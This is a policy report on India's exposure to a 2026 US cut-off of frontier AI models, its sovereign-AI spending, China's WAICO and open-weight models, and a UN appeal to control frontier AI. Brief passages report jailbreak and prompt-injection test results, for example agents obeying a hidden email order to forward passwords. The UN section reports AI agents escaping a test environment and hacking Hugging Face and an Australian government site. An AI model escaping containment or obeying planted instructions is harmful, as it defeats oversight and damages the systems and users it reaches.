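Anthropic calls India the second-largest market for Claude.ai after the United States, but India made up only 5.8 per cent of Anthropic's customer base in 2025, according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026) in *Explained*. India's IT services industry is more exposed to a cut-off than this share suggests. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the country's largest IT company, has agreed to give Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries and to build Claude-based products for banks, hospitals and public agencies. If Washington cut off foreign access to a model these products relied on, TCS would have to repair them for clients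 around the world. Its Indian engineers on temporary visas in New Jersey would also lose access.

The New Indian Express' *US curbs access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that several Indian companies had already built Fable 5 into their work, and that American companies might have to bar staff in their Indian offices from using it. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so nobody can have come to depend on it much, and Opus 4.8 was still available as a replacement. A ban on a model that Indian companies had used for a year would be far more disruptive.

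### Assurances and substitutes

The Indian government reacted quietly. Krishnan asked Washington to clarify its export policy and give assurances that it would not block advanced AI without warning again. He came away with a better understanding of the American approach and the impression that trusted partners could expect stable access. That impression fell well short of the assurances he had asked for, and it would be hard to cite in a dispute.

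Meanwhile CERT-In set up what officials called a war room, where it used other models to look for flaws in Indian software. IANS reported that these substitutes offered 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capabilities, but did not explain what the percentage measured. The measure matters because a model that does well on average may still miss the flaws an attacker with Mythos would find. In the British and American government tests, for example, Kimi K3 got about 60 per cent as far through a simulated attack as the best American models, but it never took full control of a target on the harder tasks.

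CERT-In has been cautious with Mythos, running only small experiments on limited data because it does not want to reveal weaknesses in Indian government systems to a model on someone else's servers. The Indian Express cites a Financial Times report from June that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. CERT-In also disclosed that AI agents had broken into the data of Indian companies, and the newspaper traced the agents to Anthropic and OpenAI. It is reasonable for an Indian official to hesitate to upload the code that runs the power grid, but Mythos does less to protect India's most important systems if CERT-In is afraid to use it on them.

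Businesspeople were more outspoken. In NDTV Profit's *'We Are Way Behind'*, the investor Mohandas Pai said India was far behind and urged the prime minister to create an annual fund of 50,000 crore (500 billion) rupees, or about $5 billion. The Telegraph India's *AI curbs expose domestic gaps as India Inc seeks stronger sovereign strategy* reports that Kris Gopalakrishnan, co-founder of the IT company Infosys, wanted India to build its own models as public goods. Sridhar Vembu of the software company Zoho told Indian organisations to use smaller models, including Chinese open ones, and asked why they should pay people who did not want to sell to them.

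### Whether a dominant America would restore access

The cut-off can be compared with what the United States might do if it had a decisive lead. It shows that an American government can take a frontier model away from every foreign user within hours, and that this government was willing to do so to friendly countries, including Pax Silica members, without warning. Both conclusions hold even though the ban was short.

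A later ban might not be lifted as quickly as this one. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so the ban hurt Americans as much as Indians, and American customers, companies and members of Congress all had reason to want it lifted. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to map which of their users are foreign nationals. As companies get better at this, a later ban could exempt Americans, and far fewer people in Washington would then want it lifted quickly. The list of 26 June was already a step in that direction, since American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back.

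Washington also gave up very little by ending the ban, at least if Anthropic's tests are right that weaker models could do the same things. A country with a decisive lead would have technology with no substitute, and might gain a great deal by keeping it to itself. It would then have less reason to restore access when foreigners needed it most.

The episode is not strong evidence that a dominant America would bully India. Lutnick's officials seem to have acted in a hurry, using a law poorly suited to the purpose, and they asked foreign governments for nothing. A government using access as leverage would have made demands. The episode supports a more mundane worry, that Washington may harm its partners because it is not thinking about them. A decisive American lead would make such carelessness much more harmful to India and Indian complaints much easier to ignore.

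### What sovereign AI would cost

Pai's proposed fund of $5 billion a year offers a way to test whether India could avoid this dependence by building its own frontier model. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) lists the fund among several concrete proposals in the Indian debate. Pai also wanted 200,000 crore rupees of loan guarantees for cloud data centres, hardware and chips. The fund would cover other advanced technology as well as AI, but this test assumes that all the money would go into AI.

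The first year's money would buy 160,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at about $31,000 each, the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. Assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, they would draw about 220 megawatts, less than a twentieth of what the planned Abu Dhabi campus would use. A year's electricity would cost around $150 million at an assumed 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour, a small part of the total cost, but the grid would have to supply it without interruption. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed for three months, the chips could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 100 times what DeepSeek used for R1.

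India could therefore pay for the hardware to train a serious model, but the chips would use up the whole year's fund and leave nothing for buildings, engineers or failed experiments. Staying at the frontier costs much more than reaching it once. At its rate of spending on computing in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would spend $5 billion in less than four months. Alphabet expected to invest $195 billion to $205 billion that year, about 40 times Pai's fund, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*.

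China's laboratories are the best argument that a follower can stay close to the frontier with less money. Private investment in Chinese AI in 2025 was only two and a half times the proposed fund, and the best Chinese models are still within months of the frontier. If India spent $5 billion a year well, it might eventually come within a year or two of the frontier. But Chinese companies already had large teams of experienced researchers, while India would first have to persuade many of its researchers abroad to return.

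An Indian AI programme would also depend on foreign chips. The US government could block chip shipments more easily than it could order a company to stop serving foreigners, because chips are clearly exports. Processors already in India would keep working but would soon be outdated, and a programme that lagged by two years would offer little protection in a fast race to superintelligence.

### Smaller goals

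India has a better chance of keeping its hospitals, banks and ministries working when someone abroad withdraws an AI model. In late 2026 the IT ministry unveiled three Indian models that can run offline. The largest, EKA-1 from the Bengaluru company Soket, has 26 billion parameters and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text.

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter for each token. If EKA-1 uses all its parameters for every token, its training took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a month's work for 1,000 H100s. At the subsidised price of 65 rupees per processor-hour, that would cost about 5 crore rupees, or $600,000. Data, salaries and earlier attempts would add to this, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of what a frontier laboratory spends. EKA-1 cannot replace Fable 5, let alone Mythos, but it could sort tax letters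 in a dozen languages, and no foreign government could switch it off. On the same estimate, it slightly exceeds the limit on training compute in MIRI's draft treaty, so even this modest programme would have needed an exemption.

The other two models, Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B, offer only partial independence. Their developer, ZenteiQ, trained them on Google's cloud processors. ZenteiQ can keep using the finished models, but it could train their successors the same way only if Google kept selling it the service.

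A tested fallback would cost even less. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every product that calls a restricted model and work out what could replace it. An Indian bank could keep an open-weight model ready on its own machines and practise switching to it twice a year. Local data centres would not be enough on their own. Lutnick's letter also covered transfers within a country, so Anthropic would have had to turn off Fable 5 even on a server in Mumbai.

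In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that the government should pay for data rather than computing power. Chips lose most of their value within a few years, and worldwide competition makes computing cheaper whether or not India subsidises it. Good records of India's 22 scheduled languages and hundreds of others will not appear unless someone in India collects them. The argument is persuasive for the kind of model India can realistically build, and Sarvam has already run short of good Indian material. But it assumes that India will always be allowed to buy the cheaper chips, which the events of June put in doubt. A stock of processors would give India some protection against losing that access, even if it's a poor investment.

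### What India actually funded

The Indian government did not adopt Pai's plan. In late 2026, the IndiaAI Mission still had its original five-year budget and was spending it slowly.

| | Crore rupees | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pai's proposed fund | 50,000 a year | A call from an investor |
| IndiaAI Mission | 10,372 over five years | Unchanged since 2024 |
| Mission, 2024-25 | 19 | Actual spending |
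| Mission, 2025-26 | 800 | Revised estimate, down from 2,000 |
| Mission, 2026-27 | 1,000 | Budget |
| Twelve Indian model projects | 2,194 | Promised grants and computing |
| Semicon 2.0 | 127,500 | Cabinet approval in July 2026 |

Even if the Mission spends its full allowance for 2026-27, it will have used less than 18 per cent of its budget after three years. The government could not spend the budget it had, so a larger one would not have helped much in that time.

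Business Today's *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* presents the support for 12 model projects as a response to the ban, though the Mission began two years before it. Nearly half the money goes to BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, which is building open-weight models in many languages. By August the government had chosen 20 model proposals, eight of them for small language models, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The government had also ordered its own AI computer, rated at 1.1 exaflops. If that rating is for the precision commonly used in training, the machine will equal about 1,100 H100s, fewer than 1 per cent of the number Pai's fund could buy in a year.

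Most of the Mission's processors, which numbered more than 45,000 by June, belong to private providers who rent them out at subsidised rates. But by the end of July, the 237 projects with subsidised access had been granted only 9.3 million processor-hours, which 45,000 processors could supply in under nine days. Financial Express cites a report that nearly 80 per cent of the processors are idle. Providers may have other customers, so the exact idle share is uncertain, but a shortage of chips is clearly not holding most Indian developers back at present.

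The research firm Rhodium Group, which Financial Express also cites, blames weak demand. India's big IT companies deploy models built by others and prefer global cloud services. Few start-ups train their own models, and most of the AI products Indians use run on servers abroad. Funding is also scarce. Indian AI start-ups raised $1.3 billion in a year, 0.6 per cent of the global total. Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) uses a wider measure of investment and finds that the US invested about 50 times as much as India.

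The government made its largest commitment to chips. Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026) reports that the programme is more than 12 times the size of the IndiaAI Mission and will support chip design, factories, packaging and materials. It could eventually give India something that other countries need, but it will not replace Nvidia's processors soon. The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told parliament in August that India's AI computing still relies on processors from abroad.

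In October, Krishnan described the overall policy in Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*. He warned that companies abroad could learn from the data Indians give to closed models, favoured open models that run inside India, and called for "a judicious mix" of the two while the country builds up its own industry. The policy would have got most Indian companies through June without much trouble. But it depends on someone in New Delhi knowing how good the substitutes are, and the Mission has budgeted only 20 crore rupees, or 0.2 per cent of its total, for safe and trusted AI. Ten times as much could pay for Indian engineers to test frontier models and their possible replacements before the next ban, and would still be less than the government has promised to Sarvam alone.

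## China's AI organisation, BRICS and open-weight models

Many of the open models that India's IT secretary would like to run in India come from Chinese companies, which release them for free. The Chinese government set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in July 2026 to go with them. Together, the models and WAICO are the main alternative to American AI for countries outside the race. India uses the models but has not joined WAICO, even though Xi Jinping invited the other BRICS members to join it at a summit India hosted in 2026 as the group's chair. BRICS is a group of large developing countries named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

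### What WAICO's members agreed to

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that will keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Ludovika complained early on that only the invited governments had seen the founding text, so nobody else could judge its rules on admission or finances. The text later became public, and the international law professor Magliveras (2026) goes through it article by article.

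WAICO aims to make AI available to everyone, widen cooperation without discrimination, narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, and deal jointly with the risks. It would match countries that want AI with countries that supply it, train people, encourage open-source work, and align its members' rules and technical standards. It covers only civilian AI, which excludes missile defence, drone swarms and military hacking, the capabilities that would make up most of a decisive strategic advantage.

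A Council of all members makes decisions by consensus if possible. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, a meeting would need 26, and if all 26 voted, 18 could pass a decision. China has one vote and no veto. On paper, these rules are far better for latecomers than those of the nuclear order. Membership is open to any state, with no cut-off date, and the Council approves applications. If it does so under its ordinary voting rule, neither China nor Pakistan could block India's application on its own, as China does in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

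Members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which has ten classes of contributor and an extra one for the least developed countries. WAICO can also take money from companies, individuals and other governments, if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese cloud company could, for example, pay for a training programme in Lusaka that teaches civil servants to use its products. China hosts the secretariat and can easily afford most of the work, so it will probably have much more influence than its single vote gives it.

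The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. Magliveras worries that a few states could then act in the organisation's name for years while the other signatories hesitate. A member can leave with a year's notice. None of the articles he describes limits how powerful an AI system anyone may build.

### Who joined and who did not

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows standards policy in China, names 37 members as of early August:

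| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia, Myanmar, Uzbekistan, Malaysia, Kazakhstan, Cambodia, Tajikistan, Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Oman | Vietnam, Iran, Brunei |
| Africa | Ethiopia, South Africa, Kenya, Algeria, Mozambique, Cameroon, Zambia, Senegal, Congo (Brazzaville), Lesotho | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua | Dominica |
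| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The total was 38 by mid-August, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half the world's people. Standard population figures put the share at about 40 per cent, with more than two-fifths of those people in China. That is still a large share for an organisation a few weeks old. The members include Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia, three of the countries whose opinions come up most often in this debate. Nigeria, Bangladesh, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, the United States, Japan and all European Union countries are outside the organisation.

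Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, like India, are BRICS members that do not appear on the membership list of China's AI organisation. Some Indian coverage makes India look more isolated than it is. Dinamalar (2026), a Tamil newspaper, reported that every BRICS member except India had joined.

In South-East Asia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar signed at the start, and Vietnam and Brunei followed two weeks later. Singapore, Thailand, the Philippines and Timor-Leste had not signed by then. The split doesn't follow any obvious line between the two superpowers, and Vietnam joined despite its maritime disputes with China. The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* attributes the differences to each country's development needs, regulations and technology partners.

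So far, a country can evidently belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, went to Shanghai and predicted that WAICO could become a leading institution for global AI.

Washington has considered discouraging this. ChinaTechNews reports that the State Department drafted a letter to the 35 countries that signed its AI Opportunity Statement in June, warning them against "duplicative initiatives" and adding that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft mentions neither China nor WAICO, and the department had not sent it by mid-August. An unsent letter puts very little pressure on a government like Kazakhstan's, but it does suggest that countries may not be able to join every initiative for much longer.

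### The summit in New Delhi

BRICS leaders met in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026 and adopted a 140-point declaration. In it, they called for international cooperation to improve access to AI resources and said AI systems should be safe, secure, reliable and inclusive. They also referred to an earlier BRICS statement on AI governance and promised to continue that work, as The Indian Express' *China wants to create a BRICS open-source AI ecosystem* reports.

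Neither that account nor the one in ETV Bharat's *Xi Jinping Pushes Open Source AI Plan At BRICS Summit In Delhi* (2026) describes anything in the declaration about superintelligence, loss of human control, or limits on the most capable models. A call for "safety" can cover both a chatbot that gives bad medical advice and a system that escapes its makers' control. The New Delhi AI summit in February had much the same emphasis, with a different and larger group of countries, so the omission probably reflects what most of these governments care about, not just what China would accept.

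Xi brought a good deal more than the declaration contains. On the Saturday he invited BRICS members to join WAICO and proposed an initiative on using AI in industry. On the Sunday, at a session with guest countries, he made five further proposals, which Raj (2026), in *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push*, sets out:

- an open-source AI community, in which China would support joint work on large language models and run training courses
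- a partnership between special economic zones
- a shared cloud platform for the digital economy
- Chinese help in building smart factories, together with common standards for them
- an alliance to train engineers and recognise their qualifications across borders

The declaration does not mention the open-source plan, and ETV Bharat infers from this that India, the UAE and others have not embraced China's vision. That may be true, but the omission is poor evidence for it, because the leaders adopted the declaration on Saturday and Xi did not present the plan until Sunday. Chinese diplomats could have tried and failed to get the plan into the text, or they may have saved it for the speech because they knew that a text needing India's agreement would dilute it. China can put the plan forward again when it takes over the BRICS chair in 2027, and the other members' response then will be much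 better evidence of their views.

Hindustan Times' *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics* (2026) describes the plan as led by China. None of the reports mentions a budget, a number of chips, or a promise to publish any particular model. Developers in BRICS countries can already download Chinese models, so the community would mostly add training and joint projects.

Two of the other proposals would be awkward for India. A common cloud platform might put Indian data on Chinese-supplied equipment. The smart-factory proposal conflicts with Sharma's advice that India develop its own robotics by gradually removing Chinese parts. An Indian car-parts maker that adopted Chinese machines and standards would probably be more productive within a year or two, but would then find it much harder to switch suppliers in a crisis.

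### Why India chaired one and stayed out of the other

Chairing BRICS committed India to very little. The chair rotates each year, India has been a member since the group's first summit in 2009, and BRICS works by consensus, so India can keep anything it dislikes out of a joint text. Leaving the group, or doing little as chair, would only have increased China's influence there. WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai and can take decisions over India's objection, so if India distrusts China, it has good reason to prefer BRICS, where it holds a veto.

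The Indian newspaper Dinamalar attributes India's absence from WAICO to its membership of Pax Silica and its efforts to build its own AI. The Week's opinion piece *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests security concerns and geopolitical alignment as reasons. Pax Silica cannot be the whole reason, since Kazakhstan belongs to it and still joined WAICO. Nor does building its own AI rule out a country's membership, since Brazil also has a national AI plan. But India, unlike Kazakhstan, has not settled its border with China. It would also have been joining a Shanghai-run organisation that Pakistan had helped found. In July, India was also seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos and a tariff deal with Washington, which gave it reason to avoid antagonising the United States.

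The Week warns that India may lose influence over AI rules and end up isolated. This danger is most realistic in standards. If WAICO's members agreed on how to test a medical model before a public hospital may buy it, and based the test on how Chinese models work, an Indian company selling to hospitals in Kenya would have to meet a standard that Indian engineers had no part in writing. Such a standard would take years to develop, and WAICO may never get that far. India could limit the risk with little effort by asking to become an observer, a role that the agreement allows the Council to give non-members and that would let India see drafts but not vote.

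India also loses less by staying out of WAICO than a poorer country would. Xi has proposed centres for applying AI with BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* points out that India could take part through these groups. Anyone can download the open-weight models from the internet, whether or not their government has joined.

### What comes with the file

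Users can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where its maker cannot switch it off, raise its price or read what they type. CERT-In, which hesitates to expose the weak points of Indian government systems to Mythos, could use an open model to search for them on a machine with no internet connection. Users can also train the model further, for example on court records in Tamil or on crop diseases in Odisha.

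Downloading an open-weight model costs little. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each fit on a one-terabyte disk. Running the model costs more, because the chips must hold all the parameters in fast memory. A standard server with eight Nvidia H100s has 640 gigabytes of it, slightly too little, so a user who doesn't want to compress the model needs two servers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Most health ministries could afford that, though for many it would be a serious purchase, and they would also have to pay for electricity and staff.

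Serving a whole population takes many more chips, but perhaps fewer than one might expect. DeepSeek disclosed that its worldwide service ran on about 1,800 chips on an average day in late February 2025. India's shared facility has at least 25 times as many, and according to one report most of them are idle. India could therefore offer a chatbot of that quality to much of its population, but Malawi could not. The newer systems that work for hours on one task use far more computing per user, so even India does not have enough chips to provide one to every engineer.

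An open-weight model file leaves out the data and most of the know-how that went into the model. An Indian team can adjust R1 but cannot produce its successor, so it has to wait for DeepSeek to release one. Chips, which Financial Express calls the hard currency of AI, also remain a problem. American export rules govern the best ones. China is offering the rest of the world what it has in surplus, but it makes too few good chips for its own companies, and neither WAICO's agreement nor Xi's proposals offer any.

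The models can also have security flaws. In September 2025, CAISI tested DeepSeek's most secure model at the time and found that, under a common jailbreak, it complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. AI agents built on the DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey hostile instructions planted in material they were reading, such as an order hidden in an email to forward the user's passwords. The American government has an obvious interest in such results, but others can repeat tests of this kind, and Indian officials should do so.

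In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike reported on tests of code written by DeepSeek's R1. About 19 per cent of the programs ordinarily had a serious weakness, but the share rose to about 27 per cent when the request said the software was for an industrial plant in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not claim that this was deliberate, and thought it was more likely an unintended side effect of political training. Whatever the cause, an Indian company writing control software for a dam in Arunachal Pradesh, a state that India governs and China claims, would want to know whether naming the state makes the code worse.

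Overt political bias is easier to deal with. In early 2025 Indian journalists found that DeepSeek's chatbot would not discuss whether Arunachal Pradesh belongs to India. Some of that refusal came from filters on DeepSeek's own service, which downloaded copies of the model don't have. The American company Perplexity also retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions that Beijing censors. A tax office in Gujarat can still use a model that avoids questions about the border. Schools would have more reason to worry, because pupils may not notice what a model leaves out.

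Once an open-weight model has been released, nobody can withdraw it, even if it turns out to be dangerous. This means that an Indian hospital can't be cut off from its copy, but also that nobody can cut off a terrorist who has removed the safeguards from his. The risk of misuse hardly mattered while open models were weak, but as they improve, India may come to regret some releases that it now welcomes.

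### Who uses Chinese models

Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama across 2026, according to Hugging Face figures reported by ChinaTechNews. Developers have built more than 300,000 other models on Qwen. The download figures somewhat overstate Qwen's lead, since the periods may not match and one company's automated systems can download the same file thousands of times. But Qwen has about seven times as many downloads as Gemma and thirteen times as many as Llama, and these effects can't explain the whole gap.

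Download counts are weak evidence of which countries rely on the models. Singapore is one that does. Its national programme, AI Singapore, had built its regional language models on Llama and Gemma, but in November 2025 it released a version based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It trained that model further on about 100 billion tokens of South-East Asian text, and the result can run on a good laptop. Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica and has not joined WAICO. It evidently chose Qwen because the model was good and free, which makes the decision a useful precedent for New Delhi.

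In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run a DeepSeek model on Chinese hardware, with 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend processors by 2026. The US government had just warned that using Ascend chips might break American export rules. Within about a day, the deputy minister's office withdrew her remarks on Huawei, and the Malaysian government described the project as private. Running Chinese software on Nvidia processors causes far less trouble with Washington than running it on Chinese processors, which limits China's ability to offer a complete alternative to American technology.

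Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 56 per cent of the market in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia, and that Africans used it two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, but the pattern makes sense because American companies restrict or refuse service in Belarus, Cuba and Russia, all of which later joined WAICO. Most of these users probably use DeepSeek's free app, which runs on the company's own servers. A student in Minsk who opens the app depends on a foreign company just as much as an Indian who opens Claude. Open weights protect people from this dependence only if they run the model themselves or buy the service from a local provider that does.

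In January 2025, India's IT minister said the country would host DeepSeek's model on Indian servers so that people could use it without sending data to China.

### What China wants

China presents all this as help for countries that the West has neglected. CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, describes WAICO as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide. Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* quotes Xi as saying in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Xi has also promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years. UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave the project some support. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as calling it a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative and saying that every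 nation needs "a seat at the table".

Critics see an attempt by China to write the rules for AI. Analysts who spoke to Reuters, cited by Financial Express, think China wants to combine cheap open models with a coalition of countries that follow its standards. SESEC compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of lending and building abroad, and points out that most WAICO members have little technical capacity. These countries may adopt Chinese standards simply because no other member has drafted any.

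Both accounts can be true, because an offer meant to win customers can still benefit those who accept it. They differ over how China would behave when helping others requires a sacrifice, and so far its offer has required little. The training places come to 1,000 a year, fewer than eight for each of roughly 130 developing countries, and the models were already public. China's officials complain that other governments use blacklists to disrupt the supply of technology, but in 2025 China held back rare-earth magnets, specialty fertilisers and tunnelling machines that Indian buyers needed, until its foreign minister promised that August to let them through. India therefore has recent experience of Chinese leverage as well as American. However, any model files that Indians had already downloaded would have kept working during that dispute.

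### When the frontier moves away

The best Chinese models still trail the American frontier by an estimated six to nine months. The lag may be slightly longer for Chinese models with open weights, because some companies do not make their strongest systems available to download.

A delay of that length is tolerable in ordinary times. A clinic loses very little by reading X-rays with a model that far behind. The delay matters more in cyber defence, because the defender needs to find a flaw before an attacker does. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 stalled partway through an attack that the best American models carried much further. An Indian power company using Kimi K3 could find and repair the weaknesses exploited in the early stages of such an attack, which would stop many criminals. But it might never find the weaknesses that an attacker with the frontier model would exploit in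 the later stages.

If one country's AI took over its AI research and made frontier progress ten times faster, a country whose open models were still eight months behind would trail by the equivalent of almost seven years of progress at today's pace. Its clinics would work as well as before, but its army, banks and negotiators would face an opponent whose AI was several generations ahead.

Open models would probably lag further behind than that, because Chinese laboratories would have much less to learn from if an American company kept its best systems for internal research.

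Whether China would keep publishing model weights depends on how far it trails the United States. A company that is behind can benefit from giving models away because this wins users from the leader, attracts outside developers who improve the models, and lowers the prices that American companies can charge. As it catches up, it has more to lose. Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, but continued to release smaller models. The Chinese government has not committed itself either way, and ETV Bharat notes that it has yet to define where openness ends and national security begins.

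If the United States pulled ahead, China would have some reason to keep releasing open models, because they help it keep its friends. It would also have reason to stop, since any real advance would help American companies too and it might need all its chips for its own research. If China pulled ahead, it would have a much stronger reason for secrecy. A Chinese system that could design its own successor or disable an enemy's missiles would be an extremely valuable military secret, and Xi would be very unlikely to let Indian engineers download it. Even an agreement between the two powers to restrain dangerous AI would probably end the release of the best open models, because anyone could get around limits on training by downloading those models and building on them.

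Copies made before then would keep working, and collecting them is among the cheapest precautions a government can take. India could store every major open model as it appears, test each one for the flaws that CAISI and CrowdStrike describe, and keep enough processors ready to run the best of them. That would let its hospitals and tax offices keep using AI if either superpower cut off access. Brazil or Kenya could do the same on a smaller scale, or share a tested collection with India, whether or not they belong to WAICO.

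## The call for control of frontier AI at the United Nations

A stored copy of an open model would keep a hospital running after a cut-off, but limiting what American and Chinese companies build next would take common rules. On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published an appeal for such rules. Twenty other leaders, mostly from countries with no part in the race, also signed it.

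### Three demands

The leaders give their reasons in the text of the appeal, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Capable AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic and Meta then revealed that their models had also hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The signatories ask for three things:

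- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

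The word "explore" is open to broad interpretation. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. The call also contains no request to slow AI development. Its first demand is addressed to companies, but only a government can make a test mandatory. Any signatory could propose a law requiring tests at home without waiting for the United Nations.

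In the short run, the second demand may be the most useful to poorer countries. Guyana's vice president had asked in New Delhi for a way to check the AI products that foreign companies offer small states. A shared testing service could do these checks. A health ministry in Nairobi could also use it to find out whether a free Chinese model is good enough for its clinics.

### Who signed and who stayed away

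The presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan signed, as did the foreign ministers of the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Türkiye. The other countries were Australia, Canada, Singapore, Moldova and ten in northern and western Europe, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission.

Press reports differ on how many countries signed. The Finnish announcement, President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), lists 22 leaders from 20 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which is probably why some newspapers wrote of 22 countries. According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), the Dutch government published a version a day later with 21 countries and the Commission. One more country may have signed overnight, or the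 Dutch figure may count the 21 national leaders on the first list as countries.

Six of the 20 countries could be counted as part of the Global South. None is in Latin America or South Asia, and only two are in Africa. On rough current figures, the 20 produce about 15 per cent of the world's output and have about 6 per cent of its people.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation. Australia may have had a more specific motive. Two days after the call, its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and opened non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

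The Jakarta Post lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those that did not sign. The next day, President Trump told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, and that America led China "by a lot", according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. China's UN ambassador, by contrast, spoke that week in favour of more cooperation between countries. Beijing may prefer new rules to come from its own organisation in Shanghai, but it did not say so.

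The Indian government does not appear to have explained its absence, so its motives can only be inferred. In September India was waiting for a tariff deal and still wanted better access to Anthropic's Mythos, and in February it had promised Washington to reject the "paralysis of fear". It would have been awkward for Modi to endorse a demand for mandatory testing the day before Trump denounced global controls. But fear of offending Washington can be only part of the explanation, because the UAE signed even though it depends on American licences for its chips, and so did Singapore and Kazakhstan, which both belong to Pax Silica.

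India may also have disliked joining a text launched by two Nordic governments, given its history with treaties written by other countries. Or the organisers may have approached it late, or not at all. The content is unlikely to have been the main obstacle, since in February Modi had proposed safety rules that outsiders can see and check, and his IT ministry's guidelines already list loss of control among the risks of AI. India would probably have wanted to remove the word "mandatory", though, because the declaration it negotiated for its own summit was voluntary throughout.

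Signing did not require a country to choose between the superpowers. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan had all joined China's AI organisation in July.

### What developing countries said in New York

On 23 September France convened a Security Council session on AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the members. Amodei wanted a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better means of verification, and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). His proposals other than the ban were close to what Stubb and Støre had asked for two days earlier.

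Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or simply receive standards they had little part in shaping. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* also quotes Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, who told the General Assembly that badly governed AI could expose critical systems, displace workers and leave developing countries dependent on others' rules.

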